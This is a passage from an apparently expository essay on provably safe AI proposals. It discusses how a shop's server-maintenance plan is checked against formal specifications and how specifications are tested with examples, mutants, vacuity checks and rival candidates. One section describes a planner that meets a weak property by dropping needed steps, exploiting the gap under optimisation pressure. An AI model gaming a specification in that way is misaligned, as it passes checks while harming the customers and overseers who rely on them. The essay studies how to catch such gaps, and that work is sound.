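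The comparison with Google is not very reassuring. Google's programs run constantly, and engineers correct many errors after something goes wrong, so its record doesn't show how many errors the reviewers would have caught by reading alone. A dangerous plan may allow no second attempt. The experiments with robot plans also showed that short statements aren't necessarily easy to judge, so people may misjudge even one as short as "At least two servers are up."

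davidad also suggests that AI assistants could help people understand a specification, but he warns that reading a language model's account of a formal statement can't replace understanding the statement.

A different worry is that the world is too complicated to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI dangerous enough to carry out complex plans reliably must be able to predict the world well, so adequate models must be possible. This shows at most that such a model can exist, perhaps inside a neural network that nobody can read, whereas the proposal needs a model that people can check. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that accuracy and readability may conflict in models of human behaviour, and suggest covering every way people might behave instead of predicting what they will do.

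Their other, stronger reply is that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a formal model at least makes those beliefs explicit, so people can dispute them. For instance, a reviewer who sees the list of possible steps in the shop's model might ask why it contains no crashes.

Perhaps the hardest objection concerns the planner's search. A commenter on davidad's post warns that a system able to find a suitable plan also puts "adversarial pressure" on the theorem. Dalrymple and colleagues make a related point with Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people treat it as a target. For example, copying orders to a returning server takes time. A planner that looks for the fastest schedule satisfying "at least two servers are up" will leave out the copying, with no intent to deceive, because the property doesn't require it. The search therefore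 makes a plan that exploits the gap in the specification the most likely result. For the same reason, an ε estimated from ordinary plans may be far too low for a plan selected by an optimiser.

davidad's answer is to prove the property for a whole range of models at once, in the hope that at least one of them represents whatever harm the plan would do. For the shop, this would work only if one of the models kept track of orders.

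### Testing a specification on examples

People have to supply the property, or at least approve it, so these proposals depend heavily on whether tools can help people judge it. One method is to test a specification the way programmers test a program.

Suppose an AI specifies sorting by requiring the result to be in ascending order and to contain every element of the original list. Swamy and Lahiri (2026) would test this specification by asking a verifier to prove, from it alone, that sorting 3, 1, 2 gives 1, 2, 3. The proof fails because the specification also allows 1, 2, 3, 10. In *Spotting Specification Gaps with Small Proof-Oriented Tests*, they used such tests to find and repair gaps in an AI-written formalisation of a well-known algorithms textbook.

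Feng and Sergey found that this took too long in Lean, where the effort that would cover dozens of tests in Dafny was barely enough for three or four. They therefore divided each test into three questions and had a program look for counterexamples instead of proofs:

- Does the specification allow this input?
- Does it accept the intended output?
- Does it reject every other output?

For the sorting example, the program starts with an empty list, tries the wrong answer 0, and finds that the specification accepts it.

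The method found weak specifications in two published Lean collections, VERINA and CLEVER, which people had written and vetted as reference examples. In VERINA, 13 of 188 specifications were too weak, as were 18 of 104 in CLEVER, or about 10 percent altogether. Both teams acknowledged the errors, and the VERINA team has corrected nearly all of its own.

One of these specifications was for a program that finds the last position of a number in a sorted list, or returns −1 if the number is absent. It did not require the answer to be at least −1, so a program could return −2 and pass. Missing bounds had also been a common error in the invariants Mannila's students wrote.

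The 10 percent figure includes only specifications that were too weak, and only where the method's test cases exposed the weakness. The audit of CLEVER described earlier also counted other kinds of error, and it classified about half of the collection as flawed.

The third question causes trouble when the specification is for a plan. A list has only one sorted version, but technicians can service three servers safely in many orders. A good specification should accept all of them, so a machine can't treat every alternative as wrong. Feng and Sergey suggest a looser question, such as whether any two accepted outputs are equivalent by the user's definition. For a plan, writing that definition again requires knowing what matters.

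Mathematicians can at least compare a formal statement with an accepted definition, whereas a plan for servicing a shop's servers has no such definition. Douglas and colleagues checked whether the definitions and problem statements in the Yang–Mills proof matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics. Even so, such comparisons can be disputed. OpenAI's proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, which has about 230,000 lines of Lean, led to a dispute over whether the formal statement captured the informal one, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*.

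### Faulty variants and vacuity checks

Wrong answers chosen at random are usually too obviously wrong to be useful, so Feng and Sergey's program makes small changes to the right answer, such as adding 1 to a number or removing an element from a list. In one CLEVER problem, a program must write a number in binary between two copies of "db", so that 0 becomes "db0db". Random text would almost never begin and end with "db", but changing one character of the right answer gives "db/db", which the specification also accepted because of the way Lean subtracts character codes.

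A reviewer can also test a property by deliberately damaging the plan. Suppose someone changes the shop's repaired plan so that a server may go down whenever all three are up, even if one of them is still missing orders. "At least two servers are up" still passes because it doesn't check the orders. The better property fails, as it should. This is a good way to find what a property leaves out, but a machine can only damage what the model contains. The planner's original model doesn't record which orders a server holds, so it has no condition about missing orders to remove.

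Vacuity checks look for properties that hold only because nothing can happen that would test them, as with a contract that forbids every call. In the shop's case, a misprint might allow a server to go down only if four servers are up. The shop has only three, so no server would ever go down and "at least two are up" would always hold. To detect this, the reviewer can have the machine look for a run in which technicians service all three servers.

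Such checks take little effort, and a layperson can understand the answer, so there is little reason to omit them. But they would not have exposed the missing orders, because the servers do go down and come back, and the property can fail under a worse plan.

### Examples and rival specifications

davidad wanted some AI services to look for runs that satisfy the current specification but that people would strongly dislike, and others to look for runs that the model allows but that would surprise people. This makes good use of reviewers, who in earlier experiments judged single runs much better than whole specifications. A shop manager who saw the table of orders would need no training in logic to reject its last row. But if the table showed only which servers were up, the same run would look harmless. Examples therefore help most when they show what would happen to customers and their orders,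 and not just the variables in the formula.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose that an AI could also generate cases in which two candidate specifications differ. PICK and ARTEMIS already do this for temporal formulas. If the candidates were "at least two servers are up" and "at least two servers are up and complete", the machine would show the moment when B goes down and only C has every order. The manager would choose between them by deciding whether that case is acceptable.

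Competing specifications of the same requirement are easy to produce. *FVSpec* (Dougherty, von Hippel and colleagues, 2026), an ARIA-funded project, collected 11,039 tests that programmers had written to check general properties of their code. An AI system translated 2,772 of them into 9,415 formal specifications, about three per test, because the researchers kept several versions when none was best on their measures of quality. This suggests that automatic scores often can't single out one formal reading of a requirement, even when a programmer has expressed it as a precise test.

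The source of the candidates matters more. If the planner writes all of them, they may all omit the orders. A reviewer is more likely to notice the omission if some candidates come from a separate model that has seen the shop's requirements but not the plan, or from the staff who take calls about missing orders.
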